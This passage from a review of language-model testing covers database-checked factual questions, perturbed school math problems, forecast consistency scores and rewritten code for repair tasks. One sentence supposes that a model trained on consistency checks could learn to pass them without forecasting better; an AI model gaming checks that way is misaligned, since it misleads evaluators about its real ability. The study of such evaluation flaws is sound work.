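A tester without the database would have found the 405 pairs in the first column and passed the other 261. For GPT-3.5, the tester would have missed more than half of the faulty pairs. Using more than two wordings would probably have exposed some of the repeated errors, but checking against the database finds them all without any further questions.

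Rajan and colleagues report that Falcon failed to confirm only 3.1% of the place relations under either wording, compared with 29.6% for GPT-3.5. Falcon's low failure rate is misleading because it tended to answer yes to everything, and yes is always the correct answer in this test. A few questions whose correct answer is no would have shown this tendency.

The four models mostly made different errors. Of 1,330 distinct inconsistencies, 874 occurred in only one model and 15 in all four. Even so, a simple majority vote among the models did worse than the average single model, leaving 18% more relations unconfirmed. A vote that gave more weight to the more consistent models left 32% fewer unconfirmed.

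Rajan and colleagues also tried asking GPT-3.5 for the facts instead of using the database. It reproduced only 68% of the place relations. When they used it to find inconsistencies in other models' answers, 40% of the inconsistencies it reported for equivalent questions and 64% of those it reported for chains were false alarms.

### Whether this is metamorphic testing

The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues defines a metamorphic relation as involving at least two inputs. Drowzee needs only one response from the model, which it compares with facts from another source. By that definition it is closer to an ordinary test with a reference answer, except that a computer derives the answer. Li and colleagues nevertheless call it metamorphic testing, and the survey by Zheng and colleagues includes it. KonTest's comparison of equivalent questions fits the review's definition, but its count of unconfirmed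 relations doesn't.

Metamorphic testing and Drowzee both use logical relations to make new tests from old ones. Metamorphic testing applies the relations to a model's answers, whether or not those are true, while Drowzee applies them to facts it assumes are true. MetaQA takes the first approach, since it negates the model's own answer and asks about the result.

If a model's answers are wrong but consistent with one another, comparing them will not reveal the error, but checking them against a single stored triple can. Cho and colleagues found that ordinary testing against labelled answers revealed more faults overall than metamorphic testing, although metamorphic testing found some that the labels missed.

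A tester who relies on stored facts inherits the faults of the database. It covers only facts that people have recorded and that fit into triples. Zheng and colleagues give the outdatedness and incompleteness of external knowledge bases as two of their reasons for testing consistency instead. A model that has learned about a recent election may fail a test because the database still lists the previous winner.

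Missing entries can cause false alarms, because Prolog answers no to any query it can't prove. If the database left out Bernacchi's war service, Prolog would answer no when asked whether the two men had been in the same war, and a model that correctly answered yes would be marked wrong. KonTest avoids this by asking only about recorded relations, but then the answer is always yes, which benefits a model like Falcon. Drowzee's opposite templates could avoid both problems, since they can turn a recorded fact into a question whose answer is no.

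This works only if the opposite is exact. One example in the 2024 paper asks whether Crohn's disease and Huntington's disease have "totally different" symptoms, and the derived answer is no because they can share some. The 2025 version omits the word "totally". Two diseases can share one symptom and still have different symptoms overall, so a model that answers yes is right and the derived answer is wrong.

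Valid rules can derive false facts from a wrong database entry. To illustrate negation, Li and colleagues start from the triple (Haruki Murakami, won, the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature) and derive that "Murakami did not win" is false. But Bob Dylan won that prize, and the paper opens with Murakami's supposed win as an example of a hallucination. In a real database, such an entry could produce many questions with wrong expected answers, because Drowzee applies every rule that fits.

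A rule can also be invalid for a particular relation. The 2025 paper allows symmetry for all relations named by noun phrases, including "place of birth", so the rule could derive the false statement that Honolulu's place of birth is Obama. The 2024 version keeps a list of symmetric relations, which should prevent this error, but someone has to compile the list.

Even a chain of "located in" facts can lead to a false conclusion. KonTest began with a list of countries, so "Ireland" in its example should mean the state. Ulster is a province of the island of Ireland, but six of its nine counties belong to the United Kingdom. A place in Ulster is therefore not necessarily in the state of Ireland, and a simple gap in knowledge may not be why GPT-3.5 did not place Kinawley there.

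### Newer models and larger sets of questions

The newest models in the Drowzee and KonTest experiments date from 2024. KGHaluBench covers 25 newer models, but it doesn't use logical rules to derive facts. For each question, it selects a random entity and three stored facts about it, then prompts the model to write a short overview of the entity that includes those facts. For Robin Williams, the facts were his occupation, his place of birth and his children. Each assessment uses newly drawn entities, so developers can't train a model on a fixed list of answers.

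Robertson and colleagues also measured how often their automatic checks agreed with people. The check on whether a response described the right entity agreed in 79% of cases, and the check on individual facts agreed in 88%. Both figures are well below Drowzee's 99.6% and, although the task is different, they suggest that comparing free text with stored facts is harder than Drowzee's 270 cases indicate.

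Newer models still make many factual errors on hard questions. In *HalluHard* (2026), a test of long conversations about law, research, medicine and code, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0%, which fell to 30.2% with web search. Evidence also suggests that consistency has improved faster than accuracy. *aiXamine* (2026) found that leading models such as GPT-5 scored highly on a test based on SelfCheckGPT, but these scores didn't match their results on tests of factual knowledge. Stored facts become more useful for finding errors as those errors become more consistent.

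Programs can now produce these questions in large numbers. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that follows chains of one to four relations through Wikidata and turns them into questions using fixed templates for 822 relations. It produced about 10 million questions for each chain length, and the final training set contained 1.25 million. Making the questions sound natural takes more checking. For *Wikidata Search Traces* (2026), a language model wrote questions from 2,003 sets of linked facts. Automatic checks rejected any that gave away the answer, and a second model checked that each question stated every condition and asked for the right thing. The final collection contains 1,498 questions, about three in four.

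## Reasoning problems before and after a change that should not matter

Testers can also make new questions with known answers by changing the numbers in school mathematics problems, which doesn't require a database of facts. In one problem, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys. The solver has to find the number of balls in the tube, which is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14. The same subtraction gives the answer for any other numbers. A model that can solve the original problem should also solve the new versions. If it can't, it may not have solved the original by reasoning.

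### Templates for school mathematics

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school math problems, into templates. Each template lists the names and numbers that can change and the conditions they must meet, such as the answer being a whole number. A program filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 questions, and the team tested 25 models on them.

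Changing only a name leaves the answer the same, so a tester could compare the two outputs. Changing the numbers alters the answer, so the tester needs the template to calculate the new one. *GSM-SEM* (2026) avoids this calculation by generating variants that keep the original answer.

Other versions add a clause that changes the answer. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. The first harder version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, for a total of $24. The second also takes 25% off bills above $10, for a total of $18.

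The last set, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

The table gives the percentage of questions that six of the models answered correctly.

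| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0 | 74.0 | 57.4 | 35.5 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

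New numbers lowered accuracy more than new names did. The irrelevant clause lowered it far more than either, and for some models the drop persisted even when they were given eight solved versions of the same problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

### Whether accuracy really fell

The drops from the first column to the second are mostly small. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argue that many could be due to chance, because a score based on 100 questions is imprecise. For a model with a true accuracy of 85%, the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points, and Phi-3-mini's drop of 4.3 points is only slightly larger. When they tested each model separately, three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new questions and one did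 significantly better.

Two of those four results, a significant drop and the only significant gain, are for basic versions of models and may come from errors in the published scores. The basic and chat versions of Gemma 7B have the same score and standard deviation on the new questions, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The basic and chat versions of Llama 3 8B also have the same score as each other.

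Mirzadeh and colleagues were also surprised that scores varied across the 50 sets of questions. Phi-3-mini's scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, but luck alone would produce about 3.9 points if the model had the same 80.7% chance of solving every question.

The new questions were also somewhat harder. The toy template allows between 85 and 200 bouncy balls and a total of 100 to 500 toys, so it can't reproduce the original problem. Ivanova and colleagues measured two small models' error rates in addition and applied them to this template. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. That gap of 4.5 points is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated gap was only 0.8 points, and both estimates are based on a single template.

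Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results aren't significant under their critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. Their own test treats the score on the 100 original questions as exact, which makes a drop look more certain than it is. The critics' test can hide a real drop because it treats the old and new questions as unrelated, although they come from the same templates.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used a method that accounts for the shared templates. They reran 20 of the open models, and eight showed a significant change. Four of these changes were no longer significant once they allowed for the larger numbers. None of the models was recent, and all had fewer than 30 billion parameters.

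Długosz and colleagues then changed the worked examples in the prompt to look for causes. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program for a computer to run instead of doing the calculation itself, which suggests weak arithmetic. Gemma 2B's drop disappeared when the examples listed the known quantities under headings, so it may have been matching numbers to the wrong objects. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they found no explanation other than patterns learned in training.

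*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that solving problems by writing code was the least robust method on GSM-Symbolic, probably because a model that misreads a problem writes a program that follows the wrong plan, and running the program doesn't correct the mistake.

### Irrelevant details and newer models

Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that every model did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp, which adds clauses meant to be irrelevant, so the statistical objections don't apply to this result. A more serious objection is that the added clauses may not have been irrelevant.

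Apple, where most of the GSM-Symbolic team worked, didn't release that dataset. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Revisiting GSM Symbolic: Do 2026 Frontier Models Still Fail?*, describes a March 2026 attempt to recreate it. Claude Opus 4.6 added a distracting clause to each of 945 questions. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause could reasonably affect the answer, and accepted only 117 as irrelevant. One accepted clause was that four of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls. A rejected clause was that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change the score.

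On the full set, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost the same drop as in the original study. On the 117 accepted questions, the drop was zero to two points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A second model acting as judge accepted 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero.

This is good evidence that ambiguous questions can produce a large drop, but it doesn't prove that they produced the original one. The kiwi question isn't ambiguous, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi. The filter may also favour the models. A clause that confuses one language model is likely to seem relevant to another, so the judge may have removed some of the questions that would expose the weakness. Also, 117 questions are too few to rule out a drop of a few points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual error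 bars are often far too narrow for tests of this size.

Other recent results also suggest that stronger models handle surface changes to school problems well. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) started from the same 100 questions. Only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed when irrelevant context was added, and the stronger models handled most changes of format and wording.

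Changes that should not matter can still cause failures on harder problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of frontier models losing accuracy when researchers reworded competition problems, renamed their variables or added distractions. The examples do not show how common such failures are. In Gu and Chen's tests with reworded logic questions, failures were common for one small model, GPT-5.4-mini.

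### What a fall in accuracy can mean

A model that has memorised a published question should be more accurate on it than on new versions of equal difficulty. The clearest sign of memorisation would be a model still giving the original answer, 14, when the numbers have changed and the correct answer is 120. Word-for-word memorisation probably does not explain most of the GSM-Symbolic results, because changing only the names had little effect. Memorisation is also a concern with programming benchmarks, since their solutions are often public.

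A drop in accuracy can also mean that the new problem is harder. Suppose a solver always chooses the right method but makes a slip in 5% of steps. It solves 81% of four-step problems but only 74% of six-step problems. The drops after one or two extra clauses therefore don't by themselves show that a model reasons poorly. A tester can check for this added difficulty by keeping the numbers the same size or by giving the model a calculator.

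Fragile reasoning is the best explanation when neither of these applies. The question should be new, and the change should not affect the answer, the number of steps or the size of the numbers. People should agree that the change is irrelevant, and accuracy should fall by more than it varies between repeated runs. GSM-NoOp was designed to meet most of these conditions, but without access to its questions, nobody can check whether people would agree that the changes are irrelevant. Gu and Chen's hand-checked rewrites avoid that problem, although some, such as the contrapositive, may require an extra logical step.

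### Comparing the steps as well as the answer

A model can reach the same answer by different steps, so some researchers compare the written reasoning too. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 19 science and mathematics problems, each in eight versions: the original, a paraphrase, one with the facts reordered, a longer one, a shorter one, one set in an academic context, one set in a business context, and one that contrasted the problem with a different scenario or a common misconception. The team acknowledges that the last version doesn't strictly preserve the meaning and included it as a stress test.

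To compare texts, they used a small model that turns each one into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The comparison gives a value of 1 for lists that point in the same direction and around 0 for unrelated ones. They used it in several ways:

- The solution score compares the model's whole solution with a reference solution.
- The step score matches each of the model's steps with the most similar step in the reference, in any order, and averages the results.
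- The trace similarity compares the model's reasoning on the changed problem with its reasoning on the original.

They called a response stable if the solution score changed by less than 0.05.

| Model | Solution score | Stable responses | Trace similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 70B | 0.667 | 50.7% | 0.832 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 0.618 | 67.1% | 0.878 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.529 | 69.7% | 0.891 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.514 | 79.6% | 0.914 |
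| DeepSeek R1 | 0.470 | 67.1% | 0.783 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.445 | 27.0% | 0.527 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.441 | 64.5% | 0.772 |

Hermes 4 70B had the highest solution score but the second-lowest stability. Qwen3 30B was the most stable but had a middling score. de Zarzà and colleagues conclude that models that look better on standard benchmarks are often less reliable when the wording changes. They also conclude that larger models are more fragile, but their figures support this clearly only for Qwen3. The larger gpt-oss model was more stable than the smaller one on every overall measure.

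The solution score, however, measures resemblance to a reference solution rather than accuracy, so a correct solution in unusual words can score low and a wrong one that follows the reference closely can score high. Two solutions to the kiwi problem that end in 185 and 190 would probably have very similar embeddings. The study therefore shows that resemblance to a reference solution and stability do not always go together, which is a weaker finding than the same result for accuracy. The study is also small. Its stability rates are consistent with 152 responses per model, which would mean the two Qwen3 models differ by only 15 responses. Each model answered each version once, at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the differences must be random variation.

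When the user only needs the answer, a different but valid derivation shouldn't count as a violation, because most problems can be solved correctly in several ways. One solver might add 44, 58 and 88 kiwis. Another might notice that the Friday and Sunday kiwis total three times 44, or 132, and add 58. Both get 190, so a check that flagged the different steps would raise a false alarm.

Comparing the steps can still reveal errors that comparing answers would miss. If one derivation puts Sunday's harvest at 88 and another puts it at 83, at least one of them is wrong, even if later mistakes bring both to the same total. A better check would therefore compare the values that two derivations give to the same quantity and ignore the order and wording of the steps. A teacher or auditor might reasonably ask for more, such as the same method every time, but correct reasoning doesn't require that.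 Even consistent steps are limited evidence of how a model works, because its written reasoning doesn't always determine its answer.

### Yes/no questions and rankings

Logical checks can test a conclusion without a reference answer or a comparison of steps. A tester could ask whether Oliver has more than 187 kiwis and, separately, whether he has 187 or fewer. Exactly one answer must be yes, but a model that subtracts the small kiwis every time will answer no to the first question and yes to the second, so it will pass despite the error.

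*LGMT* (2026) uses 20 metamorphic relations based on formal logic to test whether models are consistent in judging what follows from a set of statements. Across six models, changes to the symbols and to the conclusion caused especially many inconsistencies.

Transitivity checks on comparisons become much stricter when they cover more items. A model that chose at random for each pair would pass 75% of the time with three items, 37.5% with four and 12% with five, which takes ten questions.

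Preferences are less clear-cut than sizes. A model might rank flat A above flat B for its price, B above C for its location, and C above A for its size, without making a factual mistake. But a model that acts on such preferences can lose money. If it will pay a little for each swap to a flat it ranks higher, a trader can lead it back to the flat it started with and keep the payments.

### Forecasts that must fit together

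Nobody knows the right answer to a forecasting question until the event happens, which can take years. But the probabilities must still follow rules. For example, the chance that a candidate wins and the chance that the candidate doesn't win must add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a candidate wins and a 60% chance that the candidate doesn't. A trader could sell it a ticket on each outcome for 60 cents, with each ticket paying $1 if its outcome happens. The trader collects $1.20, pays out $1 whatever happens and keeps 20 cents. The true probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of the forecasts must be off by 10 points or more.

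Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn this guaranteed profit into a score. They use a market in which moving a price closer to 0 or 1 becomes increasingly expensive. If p is the forecast for an event and q the forecast for its negation, the score is

V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

For forecasts of 60% and 40%, the two square roots are 0.6 and 0.4. They add up to 1, so V is 0. For forecasts of 60% and 60%, each root is about 0.49, so V is about 0.04. The trader earns this profit by moving both forecasts to 50%.

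This score is higher for errors in forecasts near 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% are ten points too high in total and give a V of 0.01, while forecasts of 89% and 1% are ten points too low and give a V almost six times as large. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V is at least 0.01.

An earlier study by Fluri and colleagues used simpler scores from 0 to 1 and called any value above 0.2 a strong violation. GPT-4 strongly violated the negation rule on 10.9% of question pairs, compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5. For paraphrases, the rates were 12.5% and 30.8%. Randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong violations for paraphrases. Another check used quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record, which can't get slower. GPT-4 failed this check in 16.0% of cases.

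GPT-4's rate was 58.8% for Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). Fluri and colleagues suggest that complex checks may keep exposing errors as models improve. But part of the gap comes from the scoring. The Bayes' rule score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of only 0.04 reaches the threshold, while the negation check allows a difference of 0.2.

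They also applied the approach to bail decisions and chess. In 5% of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5 refused a suspect bail but granted it to the same suspect with a worse criminal record. A superhuman chess engine recommended a move, then cut its estimated chance of winning from 68% to 0% after the move was played.

Inconsistent forecasts are still the norm for language models, according to *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), because each question goes to the model separately. A model can then give a candidate a better chance of winning by at least 5% than of winning by at least 1%. Systems that combine several models also give inconsistent forecasts. In an example from *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), three models each estimated a different party's chance of winning the 2026 election for governor of New York, and the chances added up to about 134%.

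The result also depends on how the tester obtains the probability. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on pairs of opposite statements, whose probabilities should add up to 1. The sum was off by 0.293 when the researchers read the probabilities from the model's first output token, and by 0.122 when the model stated them in words.

### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

Paleka and colleagues tested whether these scores predict accuracy. They used questions about events from May to August 2024, after the models' training data ended, whose outcomes the researchers already knew. The questions came from forecasting websites and news articles. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who always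 predicts 50% gets 0.25.

The table shows how strongly inconsistency correlated with a worse Brier score across the forecasters. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Check | Rule | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same event, same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
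| Implication | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets. The negation check predicted it moderately on one set, but on the other, forecasters that were more consistent on this check tended to be slightly less accurate. One possible reason is that a model can easily pass the negation check without knowing anything. A model that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks, but it fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

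These correlations compare whole forecasters, so a user can't rely on them to decide which individual forecasts to trust. They also come from a small group of models, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores, not far below the correlations for all ten checks together. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed more than half of the negation checks on both sets.

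If inconsistency caused the inaccuracy, making the forecasts consistent should make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini by replacing its forecasts with the trader's corrected prices, for example changing a pair of 60% forecasts to 50% each. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

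In the example, moving both forecasts to 50% is certain to improve their combined score under the market's scoring rule. But if the candidate wins, the move will have made the forecast of a win worse and improved only the forecast of a loss.

Several studies reviewed in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) found that training can also make a model's probabilities more consistent. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency checks could learn to pass them without forecasting any better, and the checks would then no longer be a useful guide to accuracy.

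## Code models given the same program in a different form

A tester can give a model a program and a rewritten version that behaves the same way, then compare the two responses. The rules of the programming language determine exactly whether a rewrite changes a program's behaviour, whereas people can disagree about whether an extra clause in a word problem is irrelevant. These tests change the code given to the model, unlike Wang and Zhu's paraphrases, which changed only the description of a coding task.

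### Rewriting a program

This Java method calculates an average mark:

```java
double average(int[] marks) {
    int total = 0;
    int n = marks.length;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        total += marks[i];
    }
    return (double) total / n;
}
```

The next version looks different but returns the same result for every input:

```java
double average(int[] values) {
    int size = values.length;
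    int sum = 0;
    if (false) { sum = 99; }
    int i = 0;
    while (i < size) {
        sum += values[i];
        i++;
    }
    return (double) sum / size;
}
```

The rewritten program combines four semantics-preserving transformations. The variables have new names. The first two statements are swapped, which is safe because neither uses the other's result. The added line beginning "if (false)" is dead code, which never runs. A while loop replaces the for loop.

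Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found 94 different transformations in 28 publications. Twenty-five of these publications renamed variables, 12 added dead code, nine turned for loops into while loops and five reordered statements. Asgari, De Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, reviewed 45 papers, some of which call the method an adversarial attack or obfuscation. Most of this work covers Java, Python, C and C++. Asgari and colleagues call for tests in other languages, such as JavaScript, Go and Rust, and for more work on tasks where the model writes code, such as repair and completion.

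### What must stay the same

The expected relation depends on what the model has to do with the program.

| Task | Expected relation when behaviour stays the same |
|---|---|
| Completing a half-written function | Both completions do the same thing, allowing for renamed variables |
| Repairing a faulty function | A model that can fix one version can fix the other |
| Detecting bugs | Both versions get the same verdict |
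| Summarising | Both summaries describe the same behaviour |

Two correct repairs can look different, so researchers usually run each one on the project's test suite instead of comparing them. This requires reference tests, which a check that only compares two verdicts does not need.

A model could pass the summarising test by giving every program the same summary. Khatib and colleagues (2026), whose work Zheng and colleagues describe, therefore changed what the code did and checked whether the model updated its summary. For example, if the method above divided by n − 1 instead of n, the summary "returns the average" would no longer be correct. A model that relied on the method's name would probably miss the change.

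Names also matter in bug detection and repair, because they indicate what the programmer intended. A method called "average" that divides by n − 1 probably has a bug. If a tester renames it "f", its behaviour stays the same, but neither a person nor a model can tell that the result is wrong. A fair test must therefore preserve evidence of the programmer's intention as well as the program's behaviour.

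### Early tests of generation and completion

*ReCode* (2022) tests how reliably models write functions when the prompt changes in form. It uses more than 30 transformations that alter the docstring, function name, syntax or layout. It tested CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J on tasks from HumanEval and MBPP. One of its scores counts a task as solved only if the model succeeds on all five altered versions. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which presents the same evaluation, reports that CodeGen did best on this score among models with six billion parameters.

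Human reviewers judged that over 90% of ReCode's altered prompts kept their original meaning. Even a few invalid prompts can distort a worst-case score. If a random 5% of versions had changed meaning, 23% of tasks would have at least one invalid version among their five.

*CCTEST* (Li, Wang et al., 2022) tested eight code completion systems, including GitHub Copilot. The researchers altered 2,910 Python functions in up to nine ways and gave each system the first half of every version. Their tool, CCTest, then compared the text of the completions and flagged those that differed unusually from the others.

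At its strictest setting, CCTest flagged 33,540 of 182,464 completions (18%) as outliers; the rate for Copilot was 11%. Sometimes the outlier was the completion of the unaltered function. For example, when GPT-J had to finish a function that checks whether one string can be converted into another, it wrote a repetitive list of assignments for individual letters. After CCTest renamed one parameter, GPT-J wrote a sensible loop. The published totals imply that 13% of completions of unaltered functions were outliers, compared with 19% for altered ones.

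Two of the researchers reviewed 800 flagged completions and agreed that 689 (86%) were outliers. They also report a recall of 87%, but they calculated it from equal numbers of flagged and unflagged completions. In the full set, unflagged completions outnumber flagged ones by more than four to one, and adjusting for this lowers the recall to about 60%. The reviewers judged whether a completion was out of line with the others, so these figures don't measure how well CCTest finds faulty code. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CCTest can miss an error that all the completions share.

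CCTest can also improve the output by discarding the outliers and returning the completion whose average similarity to the rest is closest to the average for the whole group. These replacements were more like the second halves of the original functions, with relative gains of 40% on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, and 67% on edit similarity, which reflects how few characters differ. Twelve experts rated a sample of the original completions 2.3 out of 5 on average and the replacements 3.2.

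These gains don't show that the replacements work, because Li and colleagues chose not to judge completions by running them. They argue that programmers can easily fix small mistakes. In one of their examples, Copilot's completion does the same job as the original code but looks very different. A correct but unusual completion could therefore lose out to a typical one that is wrong.

### Nine changes to faulty programs

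In program repair, the model receives a faulty function and has to fix it. *Exploring and Lifting the Robustness of LLM-powered Automated Program Repair* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces MT-LAPR, a testing framework for this task. Its nine metamorphic relations are based on common differences in style among 500 Java solutions to ten problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site.

They used four models: Mistral Large, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and CodeGemma 7B. For each model, they chose 30 bugs that it could already repair: 15 from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source Java projects, and 15 from QuixBugs, a set of short programs with one-line bugs. They set the temperature to 0 to keep random variation out of the results. The table shows how many Defects4J bugs the models still repaired after a single type of change.

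| Change | Example | Still repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Rename variables | `x` → `x_var1` | 25 of 41 |
| Rename methods | `calculate` → `calculateMethod1` | 35 of 60 |
| Shorten assignments | `x = x + y` → `x += y` | 3 of 5 |
| Rewrite conditions | `a > 0` → `0 < a` | 17 of 34 |
| Rewrite arithmetic | `a - b` → `a + (-b)` | 11 of 21 |
| Add an unused variable | `int dummyVar1 = 0;` | 33 of 60 |
| Add an irrelevant comment | `// This method was modified` | 44 of 60 |
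| Move declarations to the top | `int x` moves to the start | 22 of 32 |
| Replace for loops | `for` → `while` | 10 of 16 |

Together, these changes left 61% of the repairs intact, compared with 74% on QuixBugs. Even adding an irrelevant comment stopped about a quarter of the repairs on Defects4J.

Most of the test programs combined several types of change. Over the whole Defects4J set, Mistral Large repaired 60% of the altered programs, Llama 3 70B 54%, CodeGemma 45% and Llama 3 8B 44%. On QuixBugs, repair rates ranged from 95% for Mistral Large to 25% for CodeGemma. The design leaves out bugs that a model failed to repair originally, so it can detect repairs lost after a change but not any repairs a change might have made possible.

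The repair rate fell as the number of changes rose from one to nine. Xue and colleagues asked developers to rate the readability of a small sample of the programs, and those ratings fell too. They conclude that models repair readable code more reliably. However, programs with more changes also differ more from the code the models saw in training, which could instead explain the lower repair rate.

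To test their explanation, Xue and colleagues trained a small model, CodeT5, to turn altered programs back into the originals. Running CodeT5 before the repair raised Llama 3 8B's repair rate from 44% to 66% and Llama 3 70B's from 54% to 62%. This is useful if a developer's code contains the same kinds of change, but CodeT5 had learned to undo these nine changes specifically, so the gain doesn't show that making code more readable in other ways would help. When the researchers had the language models tidy the code instead, the repair rate fell by 20.5%.

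### Signs of memorised repairs

A model may repair a well-known bug because the published fix was in its training data. Rewriting the faulty function removes some of the text that the model may have memorised. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) used such rewrites to compare Defects4J with GitBug-Java, a newer collection of bugs from January to October 2023.

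The study used nine transformations that earlier research had found to look natural. A language model replaced variable names with synonyms or acronyms that suited the context, and other transformations turned else-if chains into nested if statements or swapped the two sides of a comparison. Each of seven models received ten prompts for each original bug and ten for its altered version. A prompt succeeded if at least one of the resulting repairs passed every test. The table shows average success rates for bugs that a model repaired at least once in their original form.

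| Model | Defects4J, original | Defects4J, altered | GitBug-Java, original | GitBug-Java, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 72.4% | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 61.9% | 50.6% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.2% | 51.4% | 55.3% | 46.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.4% | 36.1% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1% | 19.1% | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 25.6% | 18.7% | – | – |
| StarCoder2 7B | 13.9% | 6.1% | – | – |

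All seven drops on Defects4J were statistically significant, but none of the changes on GitBug-Java were. The effects on some individual bugs were much larger than the averages. For example, Claude 3.7 repaired one Defects4J bug in all ten attempts but its altered version in none.

Memorisation would produce this difference between the collections, since the older fixes have had more time to spread across the internet. But the GitBug-Java results cover only 15 to 37 bugs per model, too few to rule out drops like those on Defects4J. According to the team, the training data of these three models extends to about October or November 2023, so the models could have seen the newer fixes too.

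Some of the drops may come from the way the team selected bugs. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of repairing each bug of a certain kind on each attempt. It will repair about 65% of these bugs at least once in ten attempts, and its average success rate on those will be about 15%. In another ten attempts, that average will fall back to about 10% even if the code stays the same. This effect matters most for weak models such as StarCoder2 and very little for Claude 3.7. Running the original bugs a second time would show how large it is.

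More direct evidence comes from how familiar the code is to each model. De Koning and colleagues measured this with negative log-likelihood, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. They could measure it only for the four open models, and for all four the average drop was largest among the most familiar fifth of the bugs.

The correlations are modest, although De Koning and colleagues call this relationship strong in their abstract. Within the more familiar half of the bugs, they were 0.30 for Gemma, 0.22 for Mistral and 0.17 for Llama. StarCoder2's was 0.40 but not statistically significant. For three of the models, the drops grew again among the least familiar bugs, which De Koning and colleagues attribute to general instability on unfamiliar code. Familiarity doesn't prove memorisation, because conventional code is also predictable. Such code may also be easier to repair,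 which leaves more room for a drop. The results suggest that memorisation contributes to success on Defects4J, but they don't show how much.

As another check for memorisation, Xue and colleagues made further changes to altered programs that the models had already repaired. The models repaired 58.5% of the Defects4J programs, compared with 51.5% in the main test. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain all the failures. The higher rate doesn't measure how much memorisation contributed, though, because the models had already repaired these programs after one change.

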